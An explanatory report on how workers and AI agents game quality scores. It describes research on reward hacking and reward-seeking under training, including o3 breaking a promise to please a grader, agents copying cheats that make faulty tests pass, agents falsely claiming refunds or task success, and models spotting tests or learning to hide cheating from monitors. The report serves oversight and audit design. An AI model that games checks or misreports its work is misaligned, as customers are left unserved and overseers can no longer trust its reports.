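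Many workers didn't react. At the site with no reports, 16 of the 39 had more suspicious pledges in the second week and 23 did not. Over the whole experiment, the typical worker had almost none, while the worst 5% had several a week.

### When a false pledge pays

Nagin and colleagues explain these differences with a model in which a worker makes up a pledge if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

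*bonus × (1 − share checked) > added risk of dismissal × value of the job + discomfort of cheating*

The value of the job is how much better it is than the worker's next best option. Suppose that value is $1,000, a pledge earns $2, the company checks 10% of pledges, and each false pledge it catches raises the risk of dismissal by one percentage point. The worker would pay 50 cents to avoid lying. A false pledge then brings in $1.80 on average and costs $1.50, made up of $1 in dismissal risk and 50 cents in discomfort, so the worker cheats. If the company checks 25%, the gain falls to $1.50, the cost rises to $3, and the worker stops. A colleague who would pay $4 to avoid lying never cheats, even with no checks.

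This result depends on dismissal. If the only penalty is losing the bonus on the false pledge, the worker in the example still gains by cheating when the company checks 25% of pledges. An honest call without a pledge would have earned no bonus either, so getting caught leaves the worker no worse off.

But the company's data don't fit the dismissal part of the model. Under the model, workers who thought a similar job would be hard to find should have been more careful. Instead, among these workers, each unreported suspicious pledge was followed by 1.31 more, compared with 0.73 among those who expected to find another job easily. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of the workers who expected difficulty had poor impulse control and knew that it hurt their job prospects.

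Workers' opinions of their employer fit the model better. For each suspicious pledge that went unreported, workers with a good opinion made 0.89 more, and those with a poor opinion made 1.60 more. Checks clearly restrained some workers, but the evidence that fear of dismissal was the reason is weak. The evidence also comes from one company with high turnover, and the workers were not randomly assigned to the sites.

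### One shift in Chicago

The model also implies that a smaller reward for the score should reduce cheating. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (Flory, Leibbrandt and List, 2016) tested pay schemes on 81 people hired for a single two-and-a-half-hour fundraising shift. Each worker got a list that mixed past donors with strangers from the phone book, and had to call everyone in order. Past donors pledged on about 7% of calls and strangers on fewer than 1%, so skipping strangers left more time for productive calls. Workers marked the outcome of each call by hand, and the researchers later compared those marks with the phone records.

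| Pay | Workers | Share who marked a stranger they never dialed |
|---|---|---|
| $12 an hour | 16 | 50% |
| $8 an hour, plus $8 for raising more than a rival | 16 | 94% |
| The same contest, plus a surprise $8 an hour for everyone | 32 | 69% |

Half the workers on flat pay still made false entries, so removing the incentive did not solve the problem. Some of those entries may have been honest mistakes.

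The contest also hurt coworkers. Workers could mark a stranger they hadn't called as "no answer", which appeared to pass the unpromising number on to their rival. On flat pay, 31% of workers did this, compared with 63% in the contest. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, although the overall rise in false entries probably is not.

The cheating had limits. Workers almost never removed an untried past donor from the list, though this would have hurt their rival much more, and Flory and colleagues found no sign that the contest led workers to inflate their pledges. The surprise payment reduced false entries even though it didn't change the prize for winning. This result, like the workers' opinions of their employer in the earlier experiment, suggests that workers cheat less when they feel well treated.

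### Stock apologies and call codes

Both experiments predate today's speech analytics, and neither used software to score what workers say. Field studies that measure gaming of that software are hard to find. The evidence is strongest for miscoding, in which a worker records a false outcome for a call, because Flory and colleagues caught workers doing it. The contact-center company Gap uses speech analytics to check for wrongly recorded outcomes, which suggests that it expected some, but the check doesn't show how many were deliberate.

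Workers probably use stock phrases to raise their scores, though the evidence is indirect. A worker who knows which phrases earn points in Genesys software can score higher by reciting them. If "I understand" earns three points, saying it four times in the kettle call might earn 12, even if the worker never enters the refund. Language models are harder to game with a list of words, but stronger expressions of empathy changed some of their verdicts too. A worker could learn which wording helps from feedback, without seeing how the software works.

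Workers can also raise their scores by avoiding hard calls. If the appliance shop ranks workers by average score, someone can transfer an angry customer or drop the call, and the low score may go to a colleague or to nobody. This is also an inference. The shop could test it by comparing each worker's transfers and dropped calls before and after it ties pay to scores. A manager can use a software vendor's account of such tricks to decide where to look, but vendors also sell the remedies and so may overstate the problem.

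### Training on the score

An AI agent has no bonus to earn, but a score can still shape its behavior, most directly through reinforcement learning.

Suppose the shop's AI agent ends half of its refund chats with a confident closing message. The monitor passes 80% of those chats and 60% of the others, although customers fare equally well in both groups and the shop never decided to reward confidence. If each round of training reweights the two kinds of chat in proportion to their pass rates, the share with a confident message rises from 50% to 57% after one round, 64% after two and 95% after ten.

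Biologists describe the same process in natural selection with the Price equation. In its simplest form:

*change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward*

Covariance measures how much the trait and the reward vary together. In the first round it is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.7, and dividing the first by the second gives the rise of about seven percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning. In its simplest experiment, a program chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common even though the reward function didn't include them, and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

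A model can also learn something more general than a style of closing message, such as how to work out what its grader rewards and produce it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output, and a monitor can also serve as one. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model trying to get a high score behaves identically to one trying to do the job properly whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

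The researchers, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two motives by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If the first copy then puts finishing the task ahead of honesty more often than the second does, the model is following the grader over the company's leadership.

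In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then complete a coding task that required it. The researchers tested versions saved early and late in one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted honesty |
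|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A company that tested only the late version that expected a reward for honesty would have found it much more honest than the early version. The researchers saw a similar change when a model had to decide whether to falsify a report. They also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or the law, while the way it resolved conflicts among those three changed little.

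These results come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and they don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate them on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may depend on how a company trains its model. It's also possible that the invented documents didn't work well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs repeatedly, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

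More varied training is the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson. It would probably help with the confident closing message, because the shop could add tasks in which that message isn't rewarded. It may not help with reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards does well on every new task too. Variety could even make reward-seeking more likely, because a trick that works in only one of 1,000 kinds of task is rarely rewarded, while pleasing the grader is rewarded in all of them.

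A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* supports this idea. In the model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant, even when it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait spread during training.

### Picking the version that scores best

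A company can end up with an AI agent that satisfies the score even if it never trains the agent on it. Suppose the shop tests two versions of its refund agent. The terse one issues 98% of the refunds it promises, and the monitor passes 90% of its chats. The chatty one issues only 96%, but the monitor passes 94% of its chats because it gives higher scores to long closing messages. If the shop chooses by score, it gets the chatty version, and twice as many customers don't receive a refund they were promised.

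*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes the general point with an evolutionary model. When AI agents are copied according to how they behave, how the surviving agents resolve conflicts between goals depends on what the selection rewards. The experiments used small neural networks, so they show that the mechanism is possible but not how strong it is in commercial models. Call centers can select in the same way. The older worker whom BT pushed out never learned to satisfy the company's measures, but his departure still left it with a higher-scoring staff.

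Choosing the version with the highest score also favors versions that got lucky. If the shop tests 20 equally good versions on 200 chats each, and the true pass rate is 80%, the top scorer will get about 85%. Retesting it on new chats corrects for luck, but not for the monitor giving higher scores to long messages, because that version will write long messages in the new chats too.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

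AI agents that work in teams can pick up score gaming from each other without any training or selection. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it got the faulty test to pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

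Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Adding one sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests raised this to 44% (30 of 68). In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, a second AI model reviewed the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test, so a monitor can catch nearly every cheat and still fail to stop cheating from spreading.

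Agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem later in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty record). The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so starting a new session removed most of the effect. This suggests that the effect depended on what the agent had just read.

The results varied a good deal by model and task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study by Hu and colleagues found an older Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

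All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Still, the shop should probably be careful about giving its refund agents a shared library of "successful" chats. If one of those chats passed the monitor because it falsely claimed a refund, other agents may copy the claim. A call center that plays its highest-scoring calls to new staff runs a similar risk.

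### Audits without a job to lose

Good experimental evidence supports random checks on workers, but the workers need to see that checks are happening. The fundraising company measured cheating with secret checks, and only the checks it reported restrained the cheating. Workers probably need to see real results from time to time, because if a company promised checks and never showed any, they would soon see it as no different from the site with no reports.

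An AI agent can't lose its job, so something else has to do the work of dismissal. During training, a penalty could do it. Suppose a cheat earns one point if nobody checks it, and an honest report that the task is impossible earns nothing. If the company checks 10% of attempts, the penalty for a caught cheat has to exceed nine points before cheating stops paying on average:

*penalty > (share unchecked − reward for an honest report) ÷ share checked*

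| Attempts checked | Penalty needed if an honest report earns nothing | Penalty needed if it earns half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 points | 9 points |
| 10% | 9 points | 4 points |
| 25% | 3 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 1 point | none |

These figures assume that a check catches every cheat, so a real penalty would have to be larger. Withholding only the point from a caught cheat repeats the fundraising company's mistake of deducting only the false bonus. Rewarding honest reports of failure is the better part of the solution because it allows a smaller penalty. The penalty also has a serious drawback, because training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

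After training, a check can't deter an AI agent unless the agent learns about it. Vaid's line about the reversed acceptance had some effect, but most agents still copied the cheat. A reward-seeking model might respond more strongly to news of an audit, as the late version of o3 did when it believed the grader wanted honesty. But such a model would be honest only while it expected a check, like the workers who began inventing pledges when the reports stopped.

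Audits can also deter the people who run an AI agent. The shop could write into its contract that it will audit 500 refund chats a month and pay less if too many contain false promises. The software company would then have a reason to fix the agent, even though the agent itself has no reason to change. The company would also have a reason to game the audit, so the shop should choose the chats itself and check them against the payment system. Audits are therefore worth running even if they never deter an agent, because one confirmed fault can lead to a correction in every copy.

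### Smaller rewards and earlier warnings

A company can also reduce the pressure to game a score by making less depend on it. The Chicago experiment suggests not paying workers according to how they compare with one another. Doing so had no clear effect on the donations they brought in, and 16 of 17 workers who could choose their pay preferred the flat wage. A call center could keep its automated scores for coaching and tie bonuses to something harder to fake, such as whether the customer had to call again about the same problem. Workers would try to influence that too, so the company would need to check it as well.

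For AI agents, the closest equivalent is to say less about how the system scores them. Removing the sentence about acceptance from the instructions reduced copying from 81 of 84 agents to 68 when agents could still see the cheat, so saying less does more to prevent the first cheat than to stop it from spreading. A note admitting that a test is faulty can reduce copying more. In Vaid's experiments, it cut copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

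Warnings from other agents worked well if they came early. When an honest agent posted a message about the faulty test and the rule against cheating, 20% of agents cheated if the existing cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. A company that runs teams of AI agents should therefore let them report a bad test before the system accepts anyone's work. Vaid also suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, though the experiments did not include this.

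### Checks kept out of training

The fundraising company's experiment worked because it kept a measure of cheating that didn't affect anyone's bonus. If it had really stopped checking at the site with no reports, its records would have shown no false pledges while they were rising. An AI company can keep a similar measure by leaving one monitor, or one set of tests, out of both training and the choice between versions. If the pass rate on the training monitor rises from 80% to 95% while the separate check stays at 79%, most of the improvement is probably gaming.

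Such a check gives less protection if the company keeps acting on its results. Suppose training reliably produces a version that games its score, and the separate check misses such versions 20% of the time. If the company retrains after each failure, the chance that a gaming version will pass within five attempts is 67%. When a version fails the check, engineers should look for what the training rewarded, and a company that retrains several times should have fresh tests in reserve.

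The check also has to look like ordinary work. When Højmark and colleagues put a conflict between the grader and the user into the prompt, some models identified it as a test and chose the answer they inferred the testers wanted. A reward-seeking model may therefore do well on a secret test if it can detect the test. For the refund agent, a sample of real chats is safer than an invented scenario about honesty.

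### Changing the scorecard

Changing the scorecard regularly makes stock phrases less useful, but workers can't meet a standard they don't know. The appliance shop could publish 40 questions and have the software pick ten at random after each call. Workers would know everything the shop expects, but not which questions will count on a given call. The software would still score someone who handles 500 calls a month about 125 times on each question. Some questions are harder than others, so the total for a single call would mean less, and the shop should compare workers question by question.

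The same method can expose an AI agent's narrow habits. If the refund agent has learned to write long closing messages, its score should fall when the monitor reads only the tool calls and their results. A reward-seeking agent would be harder to catch because it adapts to whatever it expects the new scorecard to reward. The shop can still test for this by telling the agent in some chats that the monitor mainly scores speed, and in others that it mainly scores accuracy. If the agent issues a larger share of its promised refunds in one group of chats than in the other, it is adapting to the monitor in a way that leaves some customers without their money.

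## Checking claims of success against what happened

An AI agent ends the kettle chat with "your refund has been processed", but the payment system has no record of a refund. The customer leaves satisfied, and a monitor that reads only the messages counts the task as completed. Advani (2026) calls this a false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. An outcome check would catch it because it tests what happened without relying on what the worker or AI agent said. Here, that means searching the payment system for a $60 refund on that order.

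With a complete log, a simple program can detect when an AI agent claims to have issued a refund but never called the payment system. A call doesn't prove the claim, though, because the agent may have refunded the wrong order, or a manager may have rejected the payment the next day.

### Repeat calls, surveys and account records

A call center can test a worker's claim of success by looking at the customer's account, asking the customer, or waiting to see whether the customer calls again. Many call centers measure first-call resolution, the share of calls that resolve the customer's problem without a second call or a referral.

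Some large call centers still rely on measures that ignore the outcome. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the US tax agency (IRS), criticized the IRS for focusing on a phone measure that doesn't reflect whether the agency resolved the taxpayer's issue. Scorecards can also ignore the outcome. According to the consultancy COPC, evaluators usually pass a call if the worker did everything correctly, even if the issue remained unresolved. This is fair to a worker who has no power to issue a refund, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether the customer got one.

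Repeat calls are an imperfect measure too. Fini's *First contact resolution (FCR)*, a software vendor's guide, recommends fixing the waiting period in advance, because shortening it always raises the reported rate. Most teams wait seven to 14 days. If the kettle customer calls back on day ten, a seven-day window counts the first call as a success. The measure also misses customers who give up instead of calling back, and it can count the first call as a failure when the customer calls back about a different order.

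### How well scores predict customers' answers

*The QA Paradox*, an article in the trade publication Call Centre Helper, reports a weak link between quality scores and customer satisfaction, based on comparisons that CMP Research made for its clients. Most of the correlations were well below 0.3 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one), and one was slightly negative. The underlying data are not public.

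In *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026), GPT-5.4 read 70,450 support chats from an online fundraising platform and estimated each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. Customers had rated 3,911 of the chats, and the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with those ratings. The model found only 31% of the chats that customers rated low, and about half of its low scores matched a low customer rating. It correctly predicted whether a rating was favorable 91% of the time, but a program that always predicted a favorable rating would have been right just as often. One customer who complained about being charged twice and getting no refund gave a 1, but the model estimated a 4.

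Satisfaction is still not the same as an outcome. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) came closer to measuring outcomes by using a survey in which customers of a consumer-goods company said whether their issue was solved. GPT-4.1's estimates of their satisfaction with the outcome correlated at 0.45 with the 86 answers. Both studies come from Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of scoring.

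Hong and Potteiger also read all 83 chats with the company's automated assistant in which the model's overall estimate differed from the customer's rating by at least two points. The estimate was too high in 39 of them. In 23 of those, the assistant was fluent and polite but left the customer's task partly undone. One customer asked where to buy a product and got more general guidance instead. The model estimated a rating of 4, but the customer gave a 1.

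The model underestimated the customer's rating in the other 44 chats. These chats show why ratings can't replace an outcome check, because 29 of them left the customer's issue unresolved. Some of those customers were content with a case number and a promise of a reply. A customer who has just received a false refund confirmation would probably also give a high rating. The shop would learn more by asking a week later whether the money had arrived, though only a minority would answer, since only about 6% of contacts had a rating in each study.

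### False success in simulated customer service

The most detailed evidence on AI agents comes from Advani's study of 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers and a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The agents ran on models from eight families, mostly released in late 2025.

| Type of service | Runs | Failures | Failures claimed as successes | False successes as a share of all runs |
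|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The share of failures that models reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to give reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its closing message contained a confident phrase, such as "successfully", and no admission of failure, such as "I cannot". A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. Besides cases like the missing refund, this definition can also include a run in which an AI agent cancels one flight, truthfully reports this and forgets the customer's second request.

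A second set of runs came from AppWorld, a test in which coding agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps and record "success" or "fail" at the end. These agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. In 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success". Another 1,042 runs by the same types of agent stopped without recording a status. Counting those as failures too lowers the share to 49%.

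### Why AI judges missed false successes

Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to separate false successes from real ones in tau2-bench. No model achieved an AUROC above 0.64 with any prompt, even when the prompt included the actions the task required. Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.64 with the closing message removed.

Confident closing language is part of the reason. Failure scores from three of the judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs that ended with such language than for runs that ended with an honest admission. But hiding the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64 and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.52, so the judges were also poor at working out the result from the rest of the log.

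Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a similar weakness in a judge that erred in the opposite direction. Using an earlier version of the same benchmark, they had a Mistral model judge whether each of 660 runs had succeeded. It labeled 99% of them failures, and its stated probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance. Counting the steps in each run did better, with an AUROC of 0.72. Success depended on the final state of the database, and a successful run could end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one. Stronger models may do better in both tests, but only if the log contains enough evidence.

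### The word-count classifier

Advani also trained a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words, giving more weight to rarer ones. When it flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. The best judge found 13% at the same flag rate, barely more than the 10% that random flagging would find.

That comparison exaggerates the classifier's advantage. The reported recall and precision imply that about 45% of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. A perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs could therefore have found only 22% of the false successes in its test. The classifier's 72% also seems to come from an easier test, in which the same tasks appeared in training. Its recall at different flag rates implies an AUROC above 0.9, but its AUROC on new tasks was 0.83.

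A fairer comparison is 0.83 against 0.64. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width and 7% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs would catch about 45% of the false successes with the classifier and 21% with the judge. That would make the classifier roughly twice as good, rather than more than five times as good. The classifier also learned from labeled examples, which the judges didn't have.

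The classifier might also have simply learned the labeling rule, because the labels came partly from closing messages. Advani tested this by hiding the 30 most useful words and phrases, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. Training the classifier on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. These controls show that the classifier didn't depend on a few trigger words. They don't fully rule out that it learned the labeling rule, because Advani selected the false successes, but not the real ones, for their confident endings.

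The AppWorld runs were meant to settle the question, since their labels don't depend on wording. The classifier scored 0.95 on them, but it was separating false claims of success from honest reports of failure, and the agent's own status entry already shows which is which. The best judge scored 0.54 on the same task. A judge that correctly failed every run with equal confidence would score 0.5, so the low score doesn't show poor judgment.

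The classifier also does worse outside the domain it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.67. Naagarajan and Streif found that replacing GPT-4o with an open model in the role of the customer cut the AUROC of their text-based monitor from 0.81 to 0.55. A shop would therefore need labeled examples from its own chats.

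Training an AI agent against such a classifier would probably make the classifier less useful. This is an inference from the fact that the agent can change its wording without issuing more refunds. In a small test, GPT-4o rewrote honest closing messages as confident claims of success without changing the tool calls. The rewrites changed the classifier's verdict in 10 of 50 runs, and the verdicts of two AI judges in 11 of 45 runs each.

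### A customer who can check

In the airline and retail tests, only the AI agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act and check the result independently. If the agent wrongly claims that the customer's mobile data is working again, the customer can see that it isn't. This may explain why only 3% of telecom failures were false successes.

The comparison doesn't prove this, because telecom is the only one of the three types of service where the customer can check the result, it had just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ in other ways. A hand-off to a human also counts as an honest failure, so a type of service with many hand-offs will look more honest. A better experiment would run the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can check the result and once with one who can't. The shop could try the idea with little effort by having its refund agent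 ask the customer whether the payment system's confirmation email has arrived before closing the chat.

### Correct results reached the wrong way

An outcome check can also pass bad work. Suppose the AI agent refunds the $60 without checking the customer's identity. The payment system shows the right refund, but if the agent skips the identity check again, the money may go to a fraudster.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such cases in runs that an earlier version of tau2-bench had counted as successes. GPT-5 read each run along with the company's policies. It checked whether the AI agent had followed the rules, described them accurately, done what it claimed, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

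| AI agent's model | Retail: correct result | Retail: correct result, no violation | Airline: correct result | Airline: correct result, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on results alone but lower once violations counted.

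The researchers read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They did not do the same for successes the judge cleared, so the true share of violations could be higher. GPT-5 was both the judge and the best performer, which is a concern because models often favor their own answers.

A total count of violations treats them all alike, though some matter much more than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found many violations in runs with perfect outcome scores, but its examples include minor ones, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, or doing arithmetic without the required calculator. Skipping an identity check is far more serious. A company should decide which steps are mandatory and test those separately from the result. A program can confirm that an identity check came before the refund, but a person or a model has to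 judge whether the agent described the returns policy correctly.

### Judges that can query the database

Giving a judge access to the final state helps on average. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models as judges of finished runs, with and without tools for inspecting the results. The tools raised F1 from 59 to 72 for GPT-5 mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect judge scores 100.

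The gains were much smaller on database tasks, at 1.8 and 6.4 points. GPT-5 mini scored only 67 on these tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 without any tools. A judge that approved every run would score about 67 if half the runs were successes, which is roughly the mix Shi and colleagues aimed for. A judge with access to the records still has to work out which ones to check and what they should contain. It can also find the right answer and then ignore it, as one judge did when an expert's note contradicted the 200 rows it had just confirmed.

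A fixed program avoids some of these problems if someone can specify the correct result. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the state of the software matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for an AI judge that worked from the agent's log. Judges that look at screens can also miss what happened. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists cases in which a setting changed without any visible sign, and others in which the final screen only resembled the correct one.

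These judges mostly run on models from 2025, and tests of the newest models with database access are hard to find. For the refund agent, it makes sense to have a model extract the promise from the chat, including the order number and amount, and a program look up whether the shop kept it. This check doesn't depend on whether the customer deserved a refund.

### When a check is possible

An outcome check needs a record, such as an entry in the payment system, that the worker or AI agent can't create just by making a claim. A "resolved" box that the agent ticks itself doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does AppWorld's status entry. The checker must also be able to match the record to the conversation and know what the right entry would look like.

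The check's precision also depends on when it runs. Suppose the shop's AI agent promises 10,000 refunds and never issues 100 of them. The model correctly extracts 95% of the promises, so the check can find 95 of the 100. If 2% of the 9,900 genuine refunds haven't appeared by the next day, a check then also raises about 188 false alarms, and its precision is 34%. If only 0.1% are still missing after a week, a check then raises about nine false alarms, and its precision is 91%. The shop could run both, using the early check to chase delayed payments and the later one to score the agent.

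Some claims leave no such record. If a customer asks whether a protection plan covers water damage, no database entry shows whether they understood the answer. The shop can have a specialist check a random sample of answers against the policy and send in testers who pose as customers and already know the right answer. For practical advice, such as how to descale a kettle, it can contact a random sample of customers a few days later and ask whether it worked. It should try several times to reach each one, because those who reply at once may be the most satisfied.

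Until one of these checks is done, the chat should be labeled "claimed" instead of "successful" in the record. If a manager sees that the AI agent claimed success in 96% of chats and that the shop has checked 3% of those claims, the manager knows how much of the 96% is based only on the agent's claims.

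## How scores change meaning over time

Suppose the appliance shop's average quality score rises from 80 in January to 83 in June. In January, half of the calls were delivery questions, which averaged 90, and half were refund requests, which averaged 70. The shop then began selling air fryers, and by June delivery questions made up three-quarters of its calls. Delivery questions now averaged 88 and refund requests 68. Both kinds of call scored two points worse, but the overall average rose because the easier kind had become more common.

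Drift is a change over time in what a given score means. The table gives five causes, each with invented cases from the shop.

| Cause | Human workers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| New products or topics | Customers ask about air fryers, which the scorer's word lists don't cover | The AI agent starts arranging repairs, and the monitor's prompt covers only refunds |
| Changed rules | The refund limit rises to 60 days, but the scorer still marks day 45 as a mistake | The shop tells the monitor to give top marks only to flawless chats |
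| Updated scoring model | The vendor replaces the language model behind the scorer | The monitor moves to a new model version |
| Evaluators' standards | After 500 calls, a supervisor no longer counts "sorry about that" as empathy | After hundreds of logs, a labeler starts to accept a missing confirmation number |
| Changed behavior | Workers start ending calls with a summary, so the scorer finds more of the required steps | A new version of the agent writes longer closing messages, which the monitor prefers |

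### New topics, words and habits

A scorer can become less accurate without changing. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps* that a fixed AI judge's scores can stop matching people's because users behave differently, the company changes its policies or the mix of cases shifts.

Customers start asking about new things when a company adds products or features. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Oracle that sorted about 90,000 support chats by topic. Problems that fit no existing topic stay in a pool until at least ten similar ones can form a new topic. When the problems within a topic become too varied, a language model splits it into narrower topics. Customers also start using new words for old requests. *High-quality Conversational Systems* (2022) treats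 this as a separate problem because the topic already exists but the software fails to recognize it.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) found that, without updates, the AUROC of software that classified forum questions fell over a year from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than chance. Retraining the software every quarter generally kept the AUROC between 0.65 and 0.70. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) found that software for moderating online comments can get significantly worse in as little as four months. Neither study used customer-service calls. A language model that scores text by its meaning will probably lose accuracy more slowly than a classifier trained on old wording, but its scores won't reflect the shop's policy on air fryers unless someone adds that policy to the prompt.

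The agents being scored can also change their habits, whether to game the score or for innocent reasons. In the earlier example of training on a monitor's scores, the share of refund chats with a confident closing message rose from 50% to 95%. That alone would raise the pass rate from 70% to 79%, even though customers fared no better.

### Edited categories and stricter prompts

Speech-analytics software sorts calls into categories such as complaints, partly by searching for words on lists that someone has to maintain. Skipton, which has a UK call center, took an estimated nine months to get its tool working properly, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Congratulations you just bought speech analytics now what*. A chart of complaints over those months would have reflected changes to the word lists as well as changes in service.

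Products also differ in how they treat old calls. When a company edits a category in Genesys's SpeechMiner software, the software re-sorts all past interactions. In 8x8's software, new words apply only to later calls unless someone selects "Reclassify". Suppose the shop adds "unacceptable" to its complaint words on June 1. With 8x8's default, complaints would seem to jump in June. With Genesys, the whole trend would follow one definition, but the March figures would no longer match those managers acted on at the time. NICE's *Manage Categories* explains that the rules in its ready-made categories are largely hidden from customers.

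An AI monitor's scoring rules are in its prompt. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, told an AI judge to save the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The judge's scores for the same chatbot answers fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 for four of five qualities, a drop that would look on a dashboard as if the chatbot had gotten worse.

### New versions of the scoring model

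Updates to a model can greatly change its verdicts. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had AI models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Of the five versions of Claude Opus that Anthropic released between February and September 2026, the first, Opus 4.6, rated 82% of the papers in the main sample as acceptable, and the last, Opus 5.5, rated 12% as acceptable. Human reviewers rated papers as acceptable in 31% of their reviews. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the two versions differed by 52 percentage points. Telling both that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't close the gap.

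The newer version's stricter scoring may have been justified. After another model rewrote the reviews in neutral language, Opus 5.5's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A check against the papers supported a similar share of both lists (83% and 87%). A pass rate can therefore fall after an update because the scorer detects more real faults. Human labels are needed to tell whether the new verdicts are better.

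A newer model can grade more strictly or more leniently than the one it replaces. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), all five version changes shifted the scores of student essays, two upward and three downward, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' average fall by 133 points even if they wrote as well as before.

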